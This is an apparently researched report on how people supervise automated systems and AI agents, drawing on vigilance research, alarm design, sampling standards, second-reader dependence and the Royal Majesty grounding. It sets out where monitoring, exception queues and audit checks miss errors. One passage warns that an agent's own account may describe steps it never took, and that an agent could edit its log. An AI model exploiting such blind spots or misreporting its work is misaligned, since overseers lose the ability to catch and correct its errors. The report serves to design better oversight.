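The engineer will therefore find nothing wrong after about ten out of every eleven alarms, even though the detector misses only one fault in a hundred. Detecting every fault would barely change this, because the false alarms come from the 999 normal hours. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1% would make about half of the alarms real.

These figures are for a single alarm. An engine room with 200 like it would have about two false alarms an hour, or 16 in an eight-hour night. Nobody could sleep on call with that many, so the limits in a real unattended engine room have to be much less sensitive.

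Whoever sets a limit has to trade missed faults against false alarms. An oil-pressure alarm that goes off at a slight drop will catch nearly every leak, along with many harmless dips. If it waits for a large drop, it will ignore the dips but miss some leaks until it is too late to act. With invented figures for three settings:

| Alarm limit | Faults detected | False-alarm rate per hour | False alarms per 1,000 hours | Share of alarms that are real |
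|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive | 99% | 1% | 10 | 9% |
| Middle | 95% | 0.2% | 2 | 32% |
| Insensitive | 80% | 0.02% | 0.2 | 80% |

The insensitive setting misses one fault in five, even though it has the best figure in the last column. Over 100 faults, it would miss 19 more than the sensitive setting and give the crew about 980 fewer false alarms, or roughly 50 fewer for each extra fault missed. It makes sense only if missing a fault does less harm than answering 50 false alarms, which is probably true of a late timesheet but plainly not of a generator that could catch fire. This comparison assumes that people answer every alarm with equal care, which the experiments on attention give good reason to doubt.

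Designers can sometimes reduce the trade-off by adding information. If the alarm sounds only when two independent sensors, both on the sensitive setting, report a fault, it detects 98% of faults (0.99 × 0.99) and its false-alarm rate falls to 0.01%. About 91% of alarms are then real. These figures hold only if the sensors' errors are independent. Heavy seas may disturb both sensors at once, just as two AI models trained on similar data may both misread the same job description.

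### From alarms to exception queues

In an office, the nearest equivalent to an alarm is a case that the software adds to an exception queue. The software may add a case because an order breaks a rule, such as a price limit, or because it gave its own answer a low confidence score.

On the imaginary ship, the program gets 20 of its 1,000 monthly rankings wrong. Suppose it flags 12 of these and the planner catches 90% of the flagged errors. She finds 10.8 errors a month on average:

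overall catch rate = share of errors flagged × share of flagged errors caught = 0.6 × 0.9 = 54%

Eight wrong rankings never reached her and she overlooked another 1.2, so about nine errors a month get through. Her manager might miss this and conclude from the 90% that the check works well. Even a perfect planner couldn't raise the overall rate above 60%. If the program flagged 16 of the errors and she still caught 90% of those, the overall rate would be 72%.

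The queue will also contain correct rankings. If the program flags 5% of the 980 good ones, the planner gets 49 of them along with the 12 bad ones. Reviewing these 61 cases at five minutes each would take her about five hours a month, compared with nearly 17 hours if she spent one minute on every job. About one flagged case in five is wrong, which gives her a reason to keep looking.

If a program flags only cases with low confidence scores, it will miss errors that it scores highly. It may misread "fire pump" as "bilge pump" in a badly typed job description and give that reading a high score, so the case never enters the planner's queue. Giving the planner more time won't catch such errors, and neither will raising the threshold below which cases are flagged, if the wrong answer's score is still above it.

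Rules that don't depend on the program's score can catch some of these errors. For example, a rule could send any job on firefighting equipment to the queue if the program ranks it below 100th, whatever its score. A person would then see the job for the failing pump in 700th place, provided the rule identified the equipment by its number and not by the program's reading of the description. The engineers would have to work out such rules in advance, as they do with limits for oil pressure, and the rules would cover only the dangers the engineers had thought of.

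Other parts of the engine-room design carry over easily. Opening a case should not mark it as resolved, just as accepting an alarm doesn't turn off the fault light. If nobody has dealt with an urgent case after a set time, it should go to a second person, then to someone senior to both. The software also needs an alarm for when the queue is unusually quiet. If it normally flags about two cases a day, three days without any are more likely to mean that the flagging has broken down than that no cases were uncertain enough to flag.

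### How many processes can one person supervise?

Automation often saves labour by giving one person several machines to look after. In the early 2000s, researchers in robotics worked out a simple estimate of the limit, which they called "fan-out":

number of processes = (time a process can be left alone ÷ time each intervention takes) + 1

Suppose an AI agent on the ship can work for 30 minutes before it needs help, and each intervention takes the planner five minutes, including the time to work out what the agent has been doing. The formula gives 30 ÷ 5 + 1 = 7 agents. While she helps one agent (the "plus one"), the other six can work. Helping those six then takes her 30 minutes, after which the first needs her again.

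Seven agents is the most she could supervise, and only if they need her one at a time. A sensible staffing level would be lower, because seven agents leave her no spare time in the 35-minute cycle. With five, she would have ten minutes free in each cycle to deal with surprises. Mary Cummings, an engineer who studied people operating several drones at once, and her colleagues later extended the formula to include the time machines spend waiting for their operator, which lowers the number she can manage. Machines wait when the operator is busy with others or hasn't noticed that they need her.

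How long an agent can safely be left alone is also harder to measure than it seems, because its work can become unacceptable without anyone noticing. An agent that calls for help every 30 minutes but starts ordering the wrong seals after ten can safely be left for only ten. Army Cyber Command's agent, which did six months of an analyst's work in two days, could do a great deal of damage in half an hour, so for fast agents it may be better to limit the number of actions between checks than the number of minutes.

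The formula fails when several processes go wrong together, which is when supervision matters most. If someone uploads a faulty parts list, all seven agents may start ordering the wrong seals at once. The planner helps the first immediately, but the last waits 30 minutes. If each agent places one order a minute while it waits, they place 105 wrong orders in total. Agents that stopped on their own when a part number failed a check would place no wrong orders, though they would still sit idle until she reached them.

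IMO's code deals with some of this for remote operators. It sets no maximum number of ships per person, but a centre approved to run one ship may have to review the assumptions behind that approval before adding a second. An operator who receives alerts for several ships should be able to sort them by ship and hand some of them to another station. An abnormal condition that affects more than one ship should count as an alarm. The planner could use a similar rule that pauses all seven agents when two have the same fault, so that she can look for the common cause.

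## How often people on watch miss a failure

A planner who supervises seven agents can pause them only if she notices that something has gone wrong. Psychologists have studied this kind of monitoring since the Second World War. They have found that attention drops during a watch, that people overlook things that seldom appear, and that people with other work to do check a machine less when it performs steadily. These effects can occur together, but a remedy for one may not reduce another.

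### Attention falls within half an hour

During the Second World War, British airmen watched radar screens on long flights over the Bay of Biscay, looking for German submarines. They were well trained and motivated, but they missed more signals the longer they watched. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study the problem.

In *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*, Shalev describes the test that Mackworth designed. A pointer moved one step a second around a blank dial. It skipped a step 12 times in 20 minutes, or in 1% of its movements, and the participant had to report each skip. Some participants watched for one hour, some for two hours, and others for two half-hours separated by a 30-minute break.

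*Vigilance and Target Detection*, a review written with tank crews in mind, reports that accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half-hour and more slowly after that. A break restored performance to its starting level. Across many later experiments, the decline was complete after 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of it came in the first 15. If the same is true at sea, a watchstander performs at the lower level for most of a four-hour watch.

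People also miss many signals before they have had time to tire. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of 75 years of research, plots results from three laboratories that showed people about 30 signals an hour. In one, the detection rate fell from about 85% to 75%. In the other two, it started at around 70% and ended a little above 50%.

The type of task affects how many signals people miss. People detect fewer signals when normal events come quickly, even if the same share of events are signals. An agent that logs an action every two seconds should therefore be harder to watch than one that logs an action every minute, even if the same share of their actions are errors. Experiments with several displays have had mixed results. In one with three displays, performance fell from the first signal onward. In others with 6 to 36 sources, performance hardly fell over several hours, but people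 missed many signals throughout. A manager who sees no decline during a shift therefore can't assume that the watcher is catching most errors.

Researchers still disagree about what changes in the watcher. Signal detection theory separates two possibilities. The watcher may have become worse at telling a skip from a normal step (lower sensitivity), or may want to be surer before reporting one (a stricter criterion). The usual measure of sensitivity is:

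d′ = z(share of signals reported) − z(share of normal events wrongly reported)

In 1963, Broadbent and Gregory concluded that people became stricter about reporting a signal as time passed, while Mackworth and Taylor found that sensitivity fell. Some researchers tried to reconcile these results by suggesting that people mainly become stricter in slow tasks and lose sensitivity in fast ones.

*The vigilance decrement* questions how much sensitivity really falls, partly because a watcher who sometimes stops looking can produce the same figures. Suppose a watchstander reports 90% of signals and wrongly reports 5% of normal events, so her measured sensitivity (d′) is 2.9. If she then daydreams for a fifth of the time, those rates drop to 72% and 4%, and d′ falls to 2.3, even though she still tells signals from normal events equally well when she is looking. A clearer display would help someone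 who can't tell a fault from a normal reading but would do little for someone who isn't paying attention.

### Rare failures are easier to miss

In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered pictures, much as an airport screener looks for weapons in X-rays of bags. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, 16% when one picture in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. They gave up sooner when tools were rare, because "nothing there" was almost always the right answer.

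Mathias Fleck and Stephen Mitroff suspected that many of these misses were hasty key presses. In 2007 they let people correct their last answer, and most of the extra misses disappeared. Wolfe's group then offered the same option with more realistic pictures of bags and found that people still often missed rare targets. An "undo" button would therefore be an easy-to-add aid for a reviewer who clicks too fast, but only if she realises that she made a mistake.

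People are also less willing to report anything when targets are rare. *The vigilance decrement* describes a 1969 experiment in which Baddeley and Colquhoun showed people a row of six discs every two seconds and asked them to report when one was slightly larger. The share of rows with a larger disc ranged from 2% to 36%. With fewer targets, people made fewer correct reports and fewer false ones.

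These results mean that better software can make its supervisor worse at catching the errors that remain. At Wolfe's miss rates, a supervisor would miss 16 errors if the program got 100 rankings in 1,000 wrong, and three if it got 10 wrong. Reducing the program's errors tenfold would therefore reduce the undetected errors only about fivefold.

Most of Anthropic's testers also approved the one dangerous command in their session, but the company didn't vary how often such commands appeared, so its experiment can't show how much rarity contributed. Research on overseeing AI has so far produced more frameworks than measurements of how often people catch failures when they watch an agent through a whole shift. The older experiments are still the main guide, although finding a tool in a picture is simpler than finding a wrong assumption in a repair order.

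### People check steady automation less

A watchstander's other duties also affect how many failures she finds. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh tested this in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (1993). In two experiments, 40 people used a simple flight simulator for four 30-minute sessions. In the main experiment, participants steered and managed fuel by hand while an automatic routine monitored the engine gauges and corrected faults. They were supposed to catch any faults the routine missed.

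For some participants, the automated routine's reliability stayed constant, at either a high or a low level. For others, it switched between high and low every ten minutes. The first group detected about a third of the faults the routine missed, while the second detected about 82%. When people had only the gauges to watch, they found nearly all the faults, whether or not the reliability changed. So participants could see the faults, but they mostly stopped looking when they had other things to do and the routine's reliability was constant.

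Experience helps only partly. In a later experiment, pilots with a few hundred flying hours found more failures than non-pilots, but both groups showed the same weakness. When their warning aid failed, experienced air-traffic controllers were less likely to notice that two aircraft were on conflicting paths than when they worked without the aid. In their review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that complacency affects both beginners and experts and that simple practice doesn't overcome it. They explained it mainly by attention, for which manual tasks compete with the automated one. They also wrote that training can't prevent automation bias. This fits Skitka's experiments if "prevent" means "eliminate", since her best training reduced one kind of error but not the other.

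An aid can be useful even if people miss some of its failures. Christopher Wickens and Stephen Dixon pooled results from 20 studies in 2007 and estimated that people with a diagnostic aid did worse than people without one when the aid was right less than about 70% of the time. The threshold is approximate, and some people have benefited from less accurate aids because they could combine the aid's answer with the raw data. The imaginary ship's program is right 98% of the time, far above the threshold. But 70% would be far too low a standard for accepting such a program, because it would allow 300 wrong rankings a month.

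In 2014, Linda Onnasch and colleagues combined the results of 18 experiments and found that, as automation took over more of a task, people did better in normal operation and had less work, but coped worse when the automation failed. This decline was greatest once the automation moved from presenting information to choosing what to do. On this evidence, a program that gathers maintenance records for the planner is safer to rely on than one that also decides which pump to repair. The second program will probably save more time, and planners will see that benefit every day but see the harm only when the program fails.

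### Is complacency just a sensible use of attention?

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued in 2000 that missing a failure doesn't prove the watcher was complacent, a word that suggests laziness or smugness. Someone with three tasks can't look at everything all the time, so even a perfect watcher would miss some failures while looking elsewhere. They wanted researchers to work out first how often an ideal watcher would look at each display, and to call a person complacent only if she looked less often than that.

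A rough calculation supports them. Suppose a check takes one minute and catches 90% of errors. It saves time overall only if:

error rate × catch rate × cost of a missed error > 1 minute

At an error rate of 2%, a check is worthwhile only if a missed error would create more than about 56 minutes of extra work. At 0.1%, the threshold rises to about 18.5 hours, so a clerk who checks fewer timesheets after the software improves is behaving sensibly.

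Researchers who defend the term "complacency" reply that they can measure where people look as well as which failures they miss. In eye-tracking studies, people who missed automation failures tended to look at the raw information less than those who caught them. By 2010, Parasuraman and Manzey themselves explained complacency mostly by how people divide their attention, which narrows the dispute.

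Moray and Inagaki seem right that the word "complacency" blames people for what may be a reasonable choice. But a low detection rate is still a problem for the ship. Their argument also depends on the watcher knowing roughly how often the system fails and how serious a failure would be. The planner usually knows neither, and it would be reckless to check a fire pump as rarely as timesheets.

### How the Royal Majesty went off course

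On the evening of 10 June 1995, the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* ran aground about 10 miles east of Nantucket Island, on the way from Bermuda to Boston with 1,509 people on board. The ship was about 17 miles from where its officers thought it was. Nobody was hurt, but the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million. The US National Transportation Safety Board's investigation report, *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997), reconstructs the voyage.

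The ship left at noon on 9 June. About 52 minutes later, the cable to the GPS antenna, which lay unprotected on the roof of the bridge, came apart at its connector. The GPS receiver switched to dead reckoning, which estimates position from heading and speed. The estimate didn't allow for the wind and sea, which were slowly pushing the ship west-southwest.

The receiver, in the chart room behind the main console, chirped for one second and showed "DR" and "SOL" in small letters on its screen. The installers hadn't connected a loud external alarm. The receiver also marked its data as invalid, but the autopilot's designers hadn't programmed it to read that mark, so the autopilot kept steering by the estimated positions as if they came from satellites. The map on the console looked normal.

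The error went unnoticed until the ship ran aground. The NTSB gives the time as more than 34 hours, apparently counting from departure, but by the ship's log it was about 33 and a half hours.

The autopilot checked for bad positions by making its own dead-reckoning estimate and sounding an alarm if the GPS position was more than 200 metres away. But both estimates now used the same heading and speed, so they agreed. Earlier GPS problems had usually set off this alarm, and the officers had come to rely on it instead of reading the receiver's screen.

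The officers also marked the ship's position on a paper chart every hour, but they took it from the GPS. A separate radio system, Loran-C, would have given the true position. The chief officer testified that he compared the two positions at 17:00 and 18:00 on the second day and found them about a mile apart. If the ship drifted at a steady rate, the gap at 17:00 should have been about 14 miles. The NTSB concluded that nobody was deliberately cross-checking the two systems.

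The ship also had a depth alarm, which the crew normally set to sound when there was less than 3 metres of water under the keel. It was still on its harbour setting of zero. At the usual setting, it might have warned them as much as 40 minutes before the grounding.

On the second evening, the chief officer was looking for a buoy that marked the entrance to the shipping lanes. An object appeared on his radar where and when he expected the buoy. He couldn't see it because of glare from the setting sun, but he told the master that the ship had passed the buoy. The object was probably a different buoy, about 15 miles from the right one, that marked a wreck.

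The second officer took over at 20:00 and reduced the range of his radar from 12 miles to 6. At about 20:30, the lookouts reported a yellow light and then several high red lights, which were on Nantucket and not normally visible from the shipping lanes. He acknowledged the reports but did nothing. He did not see the next buoy but told the master he had, because the GPS showed the ship on course. Shortly after 22:10, a lookout reported blue and white water straight ahead, and again he took no action. The master then turned on a second radar at the 12-mile range and found Nantucket less than 10 miles away, just before the ship grounded at 22:25.

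Trust in the GPS is a better explanation for this than fading attention or fatigue. The GPS had worked well for three and a half years, and the officers trusted a neat map more than the lookouts' reports. Fading attention explains little, since the red lights appeared about half an hour into the second officer's watch and the lookouts noticed them. The NTSB ruled out fatigue because the second officer had slept for about seven hours after his previous watch and napped for two hours before this one. It's hard to call the officers' reliance on the GPS a sensible use of attention, because comparing two receivers takes little time and running a cruise ship onto shoals can do great harm.

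A planner makes the same mistake if she checks a language model's ranking against the model's own summary of the repair request, because the two will agree, as the autopilot's two positions did.

### Tired crews with other duties

The officers of the *Royal Majesty* were well rested, but many naval officers are not. In a 2021 report based partly on a survey, GAO estimated that only about 14% of officers on US Navy ships got the seven hours of sleep a day that the Navy considers enough. It also found that ships had roughly 15% fewer enlisted sailors than the Navy needed, according to its own workload studies, so the sailors aboard had to share the extra work.

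Tired people are also poor judges of how tired they are. In an experiment reported in 2003, Hans Van Dongen and colleagues limited healthy adults to four, six or eight hours in bed a night for two weeks. By the end, those who had six hours or less did about as badly on tests of attention as people who had gone one or two nights without sleep, though they felt only slightly sleepy. An officer who sincerely says she is fine to watch an agent overnight may therefore be wrong.

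The watch rotation can make this worse. Many US Navy crews used to work a 15-hour cycle of five hours on watch and ten off. A sailor who started a watch at 07:00 started the next at 22:00 and the one after that at 13:00 the following day, so he couldn't sleep at regular times. Researchers at the Naval Postgraduate School found that sailors on this rotation reacted more slowly than others who stood three hours on and nine off, at the same times every day. After two fatal collisions in 2017, the Navy told its surface ships to use rotations that follow a 24-hour day.

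Sailors fill their off-watch hours with maintenance, training and paperwork. If software takes over some of the paperwork, crews may get more sleep, which would make them better at watching everything else. But if commanders use the saved hours for other tasks and ask the watchstander to monitor the software as well, they will recreate the conditions of the 1993 simulator, where people with several tasks found only a third of the failures.

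The sleep figures don't measure how many failures tired crews miss. GAO's survey relied on officers' reports of their own sleep, and laboratory tests of attention use signals much simpler than a wrong part number. A command could reasonably treat detection rates from rested volunteers as optimistic for its own night watches.

### What has helped in tests

Routine automated work has most of the features that make failures hard to detect. Errors are rare among a fast stream of correct items, the person in charge has other duties, and the software usually keeps producing normal-looking output after an error. Gaube and colleagues argue that catching errors depends on how detectable they are, as well as on the overseer's ability. Urging people to concentrate won't change this. Mackworth told one group that a (fictitious) aircraft was entering a danger zone and that they should expect more signals,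 but this had no effect on their performance.

Breaks have the best evidence. A half-hour break restored performance in Mackworth's test, and *The vigilance decrement* describes a 1958 experiment in which a 30-second interruption every five minutes greatly reduced the decline. Two clerks who each watch an agent for half an hour and then swap jobs would get much of this benefit without extra staff. This would be harder for a bridge crew, because information can be lost at every change of watch. The chief officer of the *Royal Majesty*, for example, didn't tell his relief that he had never actually seen the buoy.

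Varied work helps if people do one task after another, but it hurts if they have to do several at once, as the 1993 experiment shows. Parasuraman and two colleagues found in 1996 that people were better at detecting the automation's failures after doing the task manually for ten minutes. The planner could similarly rank a few dozen jobs herself each week.

Planting test faults makes failures less rare. Airport screeners already see fictitious weapons in some X-ray images, and Wolfe's group found that short bursts of practice with frequent targets and feedback reduced misses when targets became rare again. Suppose someone adds 80 false rankings to the imaginary ship's monthly list, so that about 9% of the items are wrong instead of 2%. If the planner's miss rate fell from 30% to 16%, as it did with Wolfe's pictures, she would catch about three more of the 20 real errors each month. But frequent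 targets also make people more willing to report things that aren't there, and wrongly changing three more of the 980 correct rankings would cancel the gain. Whoever plants the errors should therefore count both the errors she misses and the correct rankings she changes.

Practice can eliminate the decline for some signals. *Vigilance and Target Detection* describes an experiment in which people practised for several hundred trials until detection became automatic, and their performance then stayed steady throughout the watch. This should work for a warning light that always means the same thing, but probably not for a language model, which can keep making new kinds of mistakes.

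Better displays reduce how much watching people have to do. In experiments, people detected more signals when these were stronger, lasted longer (up to about four seconds) or could be seen and heard at the same time. The *Royal Majesty*'s receiver instead chirped for one second in another room. The NTSB recommended alarms that continue until someone silences them, and navigation systems that compare independent position receivers and alert the crew when they disagree. It thought such a comparison might have prevented the accident. The autopilot's manual had warned that an officer might lose interest in "overseeing a faultlessly functioning system", and suggested automating the supervision as the next step.

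The equivalent for the repair list would be a rule that compares each ranking with the original job record and the equipment number, and displays a lasting warning on the planner's screen if they don't match. Like the exception queue, the rule would need a check that it still works, such as an occasional deliberate mismatch.

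## Checking finished work by sample, second reader and record

Checks on finished work give people another chance to catch errors that the approver or the watchstander missed. They also take less time than approving every action, because a reviewer can read part of a batch and choose when to do it. The drawback is that the software acts first, so its errors stay in place until somebody looks.

### When can a later check replace approval?

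A later check can replace approval only if people can undo an error and will find it before it does harm. The second condition depends on the whole delay:

time between checks + time to review + time to undo < time until harm

Suppose the ordering agent on the imaginary ship buys the wrong seal, and the supplier takes five days to ship it. If the agent places the order just after a weekly review, the next one comes too late to stop the shipment. A review every two days is soon enough if the planner needs no more than a day to read the orders and cancel the bad ones.

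A tag-out fails the test because a sailor may start work on the equipment within minutes. An email to someone off the ship also fails, because the sender can't take back what the recipient has read. The pump in 700th place is harder to judge. Anyone can move it up the list, but nobody knows how many weeks it will last, so a monthly review might not come in time. The crew should assume that a monthly review will be too late for firefighting equipment.

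Errors also get harder to undo as other people act on them. A clerk can correct a wrong quantity in a purchase record the same afternoon. A month later, the budget office may have used the figure in a forecast and the warehouse may have changed its order, and correcting the record does not fix the forecast or the order.

### How many items should a reviewer read?

If a reviewer picks items at random, the chance that her sample of n items contains at least one error is:

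1 − (1 − error rate)^n

If 2% of items contain errors, a reviewer who recognises every error she reads needs a sample of 149 items to have a 95% chance of finding at least one. If she catches only 90% of the errors she reads, she will detect errors in 1.8% of items and needs a sample of 165. If she caught only 35%, like the students in Skitka's first experiment, she would need 427.

The formula has no term for the size of the batch, so 149 items are about as informative for 10,000 requisitions as for 1,000 repair jobs. The error rate matters much more, as these figures for a perfect reader show:

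| True error rate | Items needed for a 95% chance of finding an error | Chance of finding an error in 149 items |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | over 99% |
| 2% | 149 | 95% |
| 0.5% | 598 | 53% |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 14% |

Checking a sample measures the quality of a list but does little to improve it. On the ship, a sample of 149 jobs contains about three of the month's 20 wrong rankings. The planner can correct those three, but the other 17 remain, so her catch rate in the escape formula is 15% at best. Somebody therefore has to decide beforehand what the planner does when a sample contains an error. She might read the rest of the list, or look for the cause and have the program rank everything again.

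A sample with no errors, like an agent's error-free run, only sets an upper limit on the error rate. If a check of 149 jobs finds no errors, the list could still contain nearly 20 errors (at 95% confidence).

### What the military's sampling standards add

Armed forces checked work by sample long before they had office software, because testing every shell would use up the ammunition. DoD first issued its best-known standard for sampling deliveries, MIL-STD-105, in 1950 and cancelled it in 1995 in favour of a very similar commercial standard.

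The standard made the amount of checking depend on recent results. If two out of five successive batches failed, inspectors switched to a tighter check and returned to the normal one only after five in a row passed. After ten good batches, they could switch to a lighter check if production was steady. If batches kept failing under the tighter check, inspectors stopped accepting deliveries until the supplier dealt with the cause. A later standard, MIL-STD-1916, kept the switching rules but required inspectors to reject any batch whose sample contained a defect.

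These rules would suit a repair office well. They let people check software less when it performs well, but require more checking when results get worse, so a manager who is short of staff can't keep using the small sample after a bad month. They also allow the lighter check only while production is steady, so each update to a language model should end it.

A batch with errors can still pass if the reader overlooks them, so ten samples wrongly marked clean by a careless reader would lead to lighter checks on the software. Rejecting a batch for any error can also be wasteful when the software is good. At an error rate of 0.1%, about one batch in seven would still fail with a sample of 149.

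The US Navy has adopted something similar for maintenance by sailors. Naval Surface Force, U.S. Pacific Fleet describes 3-M 365, which replaces uniform spot checks with a schedule based on each ship's performance and risks. If a system aboard begins to cause concern, staff can add it to a "Troubled Systems List" so that it gets more frequent spot checks, often within a week. The published account gives no rule for when the extra checks end. Checks focused on known problems can't show how well the rest of the ship is doing, so some checks should still be random.

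### Why random samples miss clustered errors

Errors in automated work often have one cause and affect one kind of case. Suppose a bot updates 10,000 requisitions a day and gets 20 wrong, all for the same type of valve. The overall error rate is only 0.2%, even though the bot gets every requisition for that valve wrong. A random sample of 149 requisitions from each day would include at least one of the 20 only about one day in four.

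The usual remedy is to divide the work into groups, read every item in the groups where a mistake would be most dangerous, and sample each of the others. If 30 of the ship's 1,000 jobs concern firefighting equipment, the planner could read all 30 in two and a half hours, at five minutes each, and take her random sample from the other 970. This works only if she chooses the right groups, and she is unlikely to make a separate group for jobs that one sailor describes in unusual abbreviations.

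Errors can also cluster in time. If a fault lasts for one day and the reviewer reads a single day's work each month, she will probably miss it, however many of that day's records she reads. She is more likely to catch it if she spreads the same number of readings over the month.

FedScoop's *Navy's Ashley Elizabeth Evans on maximizing automation value*, a May 2026 interview with a Navy financial-systems official, reports that the department has deployed over 500 office bots and freed more than two million hours of staff time. Some of that time could be used to check samples of the bots' work. The department sets priorities by hours saved, dollars saved, mission impact and speed to value. The published summary mentions no error rates or checks.

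Reading 149 records a month from each of 500 bots, at a minute per record, would take about 14,900 hours a year. FedScoop doesn't give the period over which the Navy saved its two million hours, but even if it was five years, the checks would use less than 4% of the saving. A single sample of 149 across all the bots would take far less time but would be nearly useless, since it would leave at least 351 bots unchecked.

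Checking one record of each kind is a better way to review a bot that follows fixed rules than drawing a monthly random sample. Such a bot treats similar records alike, so a reviewer learns more from one record of each kind than from 149 of the most common kind. She should also read the first records the bot processes after any change to the forms or software it uses. The Navy's reviewers will soon have many such changes to check, because the Navy is moving its main business system from an older SAP product to a newer one. These checks would also provide some of the in-service monitoring that DoD's September 2026 instruction requires for AI.

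### Does a second reader help?

A second reader should help most when the first misses many errors. If each reader misses 10% of errors and their mistakes are independent, together they miss 1%. At the ship's rate of 20 errors a month, one would get past both readers about every five months.

The nuclear industry has long doubted that two people's mistakes are independent. Swain and Guttmann (1980), in *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications*, set out a method for estimating how often plant staff make errors, and published the final edition in 1983. It includes five levels of dependence between one failure and the next. If k is the share of errors that the second reader would miss on her own, the share she misses among those the first reader has already missed is:

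a + (1 − a) × k

Here a is the degree of dependence, which the handbook sets at 0, 1/20, 1/7, 1/2 or 1. With "high" dependence (1/2), the formula becomes (1 + k) ÷ 2. For two readers who each miss 10%:

| Dependence | Second reader misses, of what the first missed | Both miss | Of 20 errors, escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 10% | 1% | 0.2 |
| Low | 14.5% | 1.5% | 0.3 |
| Moderate | 23% | 2.3% | 0.5 |
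| High | 55% | 5.5% | 1.1 |
| Complete | 100% | 10% | 2 |

With high dependence, a second reader who spent another 17 hours on the list would find about one more error a month.

Readers can become dependent by influencing each other. The second may relax on seeing the first's signature, or may be a junior who doesn't like to contradict a chief. The first may hurry because she knows that someone else will look. According to Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, analysts who use the handbook choose a level of dependence partly by asking how close together two tasks are in time and place, and whether they serve related functions. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has since developed another model, which it says addresses how one person's failure changes the circumstances in which the next person acts.

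Readers who never meet can still miss the same errors, because some errors are harder to see than others. Suppose one error in ten leaves no trace in the maintenance records that two readers both use, and they catch all the rest. Each reader misses 10% of the errors, and the two together also miss 10%. A third and a fourth reader of the same records would add nothing, because somebody would have to inspect the equipment itself to find the remaining errors.

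There is little reason to trust the handbook's numbers as measurements. Swain's *Summary of Project to Develop Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis* (1978), which preceded the handbook, described its data as "derived" and its error probabilities as generic. Yang and Park write that the degrees of dependence had no documented technical basis. The handbook recommended revising them when data became available, but analysts have used them unchanged for over 40 years.

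Yang and Park have begun to test them, using results from students who ran a simulated reactor. In their eight example pairs of tasks, dependence ranged from 20% to 100% and was often at or above the handbook's "high" level. These results are very preliminary. Each figure is based on 12 to 16 trials, and both tasks failed in only one or two of those. Every pair had at least one such double failure, so the examples leave out any pair that would have shown no dependence. The same student also did both tasks, so the study is better evidence about one person's successive mistakes than about a second reader's.

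So the 5.5% is useful mainly as a warning against assuming 1%. The only direct evidence from the automation bias experiments is discouraging, since adding a second crew member in Skitka's simulator made no measurable difference. To get more from a second reader, a command can hide the first reader's answer and provide a different source, such as the inspection report instead of the program's summary. Yang and Park's early analysis gives some support for this, since dependence was lower when the two tasks used different parts of the display.

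### What the record must hold

A reviewer who finds an order for the wrong seal needs to trace the error to the step that caused it, or she can't tell whether other orders have the same fault. A misread part number carries through every later step, so the record has to cover the whole run, beginning with the repair request as the agent received it.

The record should identify the versions of the model, its instructions and the parts list that were in use, and include the passages the agent read. It should also list every action in order, with the account the agent used, any approval, the result, and the value each change replaced.

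The agent's own explanation can't replace its log, because it may describe a sensible procedure that the agent didn't follow. The reviewer can't rely on running the task again either, because a language model may answer differently the second time and somebody may have changed the parts list in between. The agent shouldn't have permission to edit the log.

An office can test its records with little effort by giving one finished order to a colleague who had no part in it. If the colleague can't find out which document the part number came from, the record is incomplete.

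### Measuring the checker with planted errors

Records show what a reviewer did but not how many errors she missed, so measuring the share she catches still requires planting errors in the work she checks. Planting them is safer in finished work than at an approval gate, because they can go into a copy of the work that only the reviewer sees.

A small test gives only a rough estimate of a reviewer's catch rate. If she finds 15 of 20 planted errors, her measured rate is 75%, but her true rate could easily be anywhere from 51% to 91%. If she finds 75 of 100, the range narrows to between 65% and 83%. An office could collect 100 results over several months, as long as neither the software nor the reviewer's workload changes much in that time.

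The planted errors also have to resemble real ones. A fire pump placed last despite a note saying "urgent" is too easy to spot, and a reviewer who catches it may still miss a plausible misreading. The best source is a file of mistakes the software has made. Such a file leaves out the kinds of mistake that nobody has noticed yet, so the measured catch rate will probably be too high.

The catch rate can then correct the result of a sample:

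estimated error rate = errors found ÷ (items read × catch rate)

Suppose the planner reads 165 jobs and finds three errors, a rate of 1.8%. If the planner catches 75% of the errors present, the list's estimated error rate is 2.4%.

Two readers can provide a rough estimate of how many errors remain, without any planted errors. Suppose the first finds 12 wrong rankings and the second finds 10, including six that the first also found. The second reader found half of the first reader's 12, so she probably found about half of all the errors, which suggests a total of 20. Together they have found 16, leaving about four. If both readers tend to notice the same easy errors, though, the overlap will be too large and the estimate too low.

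### The classification pilot

In October 2026, DoD ordered a trial of AI in security classification, where some errors are permanent. *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (Lawrence, 2026) describes a memo in which Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg calls for a small-scale deployment of automated classification. The trial will use the Air Force's Automated Classification Management Environment (ACME), a set of AI-aided tools. ExecutiveGov dates the memo to 5 October and reports that the deployment must happen within 180 days, which means by early April 2027.

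In an August notice to industry, the Air Force blamed outdated manual procedures for the present system's high error rates and frequent over-classification, and mentioned a backlog of roughly 140 million paper pages. At a minute a page, reading it all would take about 2.3 million hours, or 1,170 people working for a year. The small pilot is unlikely to attempt this, but the size of the backlog explains why DoD would like software to do the reading, and why people can't then check every page.

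Measuring the software's error rate would be quite easy. If it got one page in 10,000 wrong, a reviewer who never missed an error would need to read about 30,000 pages to have a 95% chance of finding one, which would take 500 hours. Finding every error would be much harder, because the same rate would leave 14,000 wrong pages in the backlog.

How much those pages matter depends on which way the software erred. If it marks a harmless page secret, the page is withheld until a later check corrects the mark. Josh Wallin, who studies military AI at the Center for a New American Security, told Lawrence that over-classification can keep information from coalition partners who need it. If the software marks a secret page as fit for release and somebody publishes it, no later check can undo the release. Wallin worries about this second case, in which a page is misclassified and shared and "someone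 [does] not catch it".

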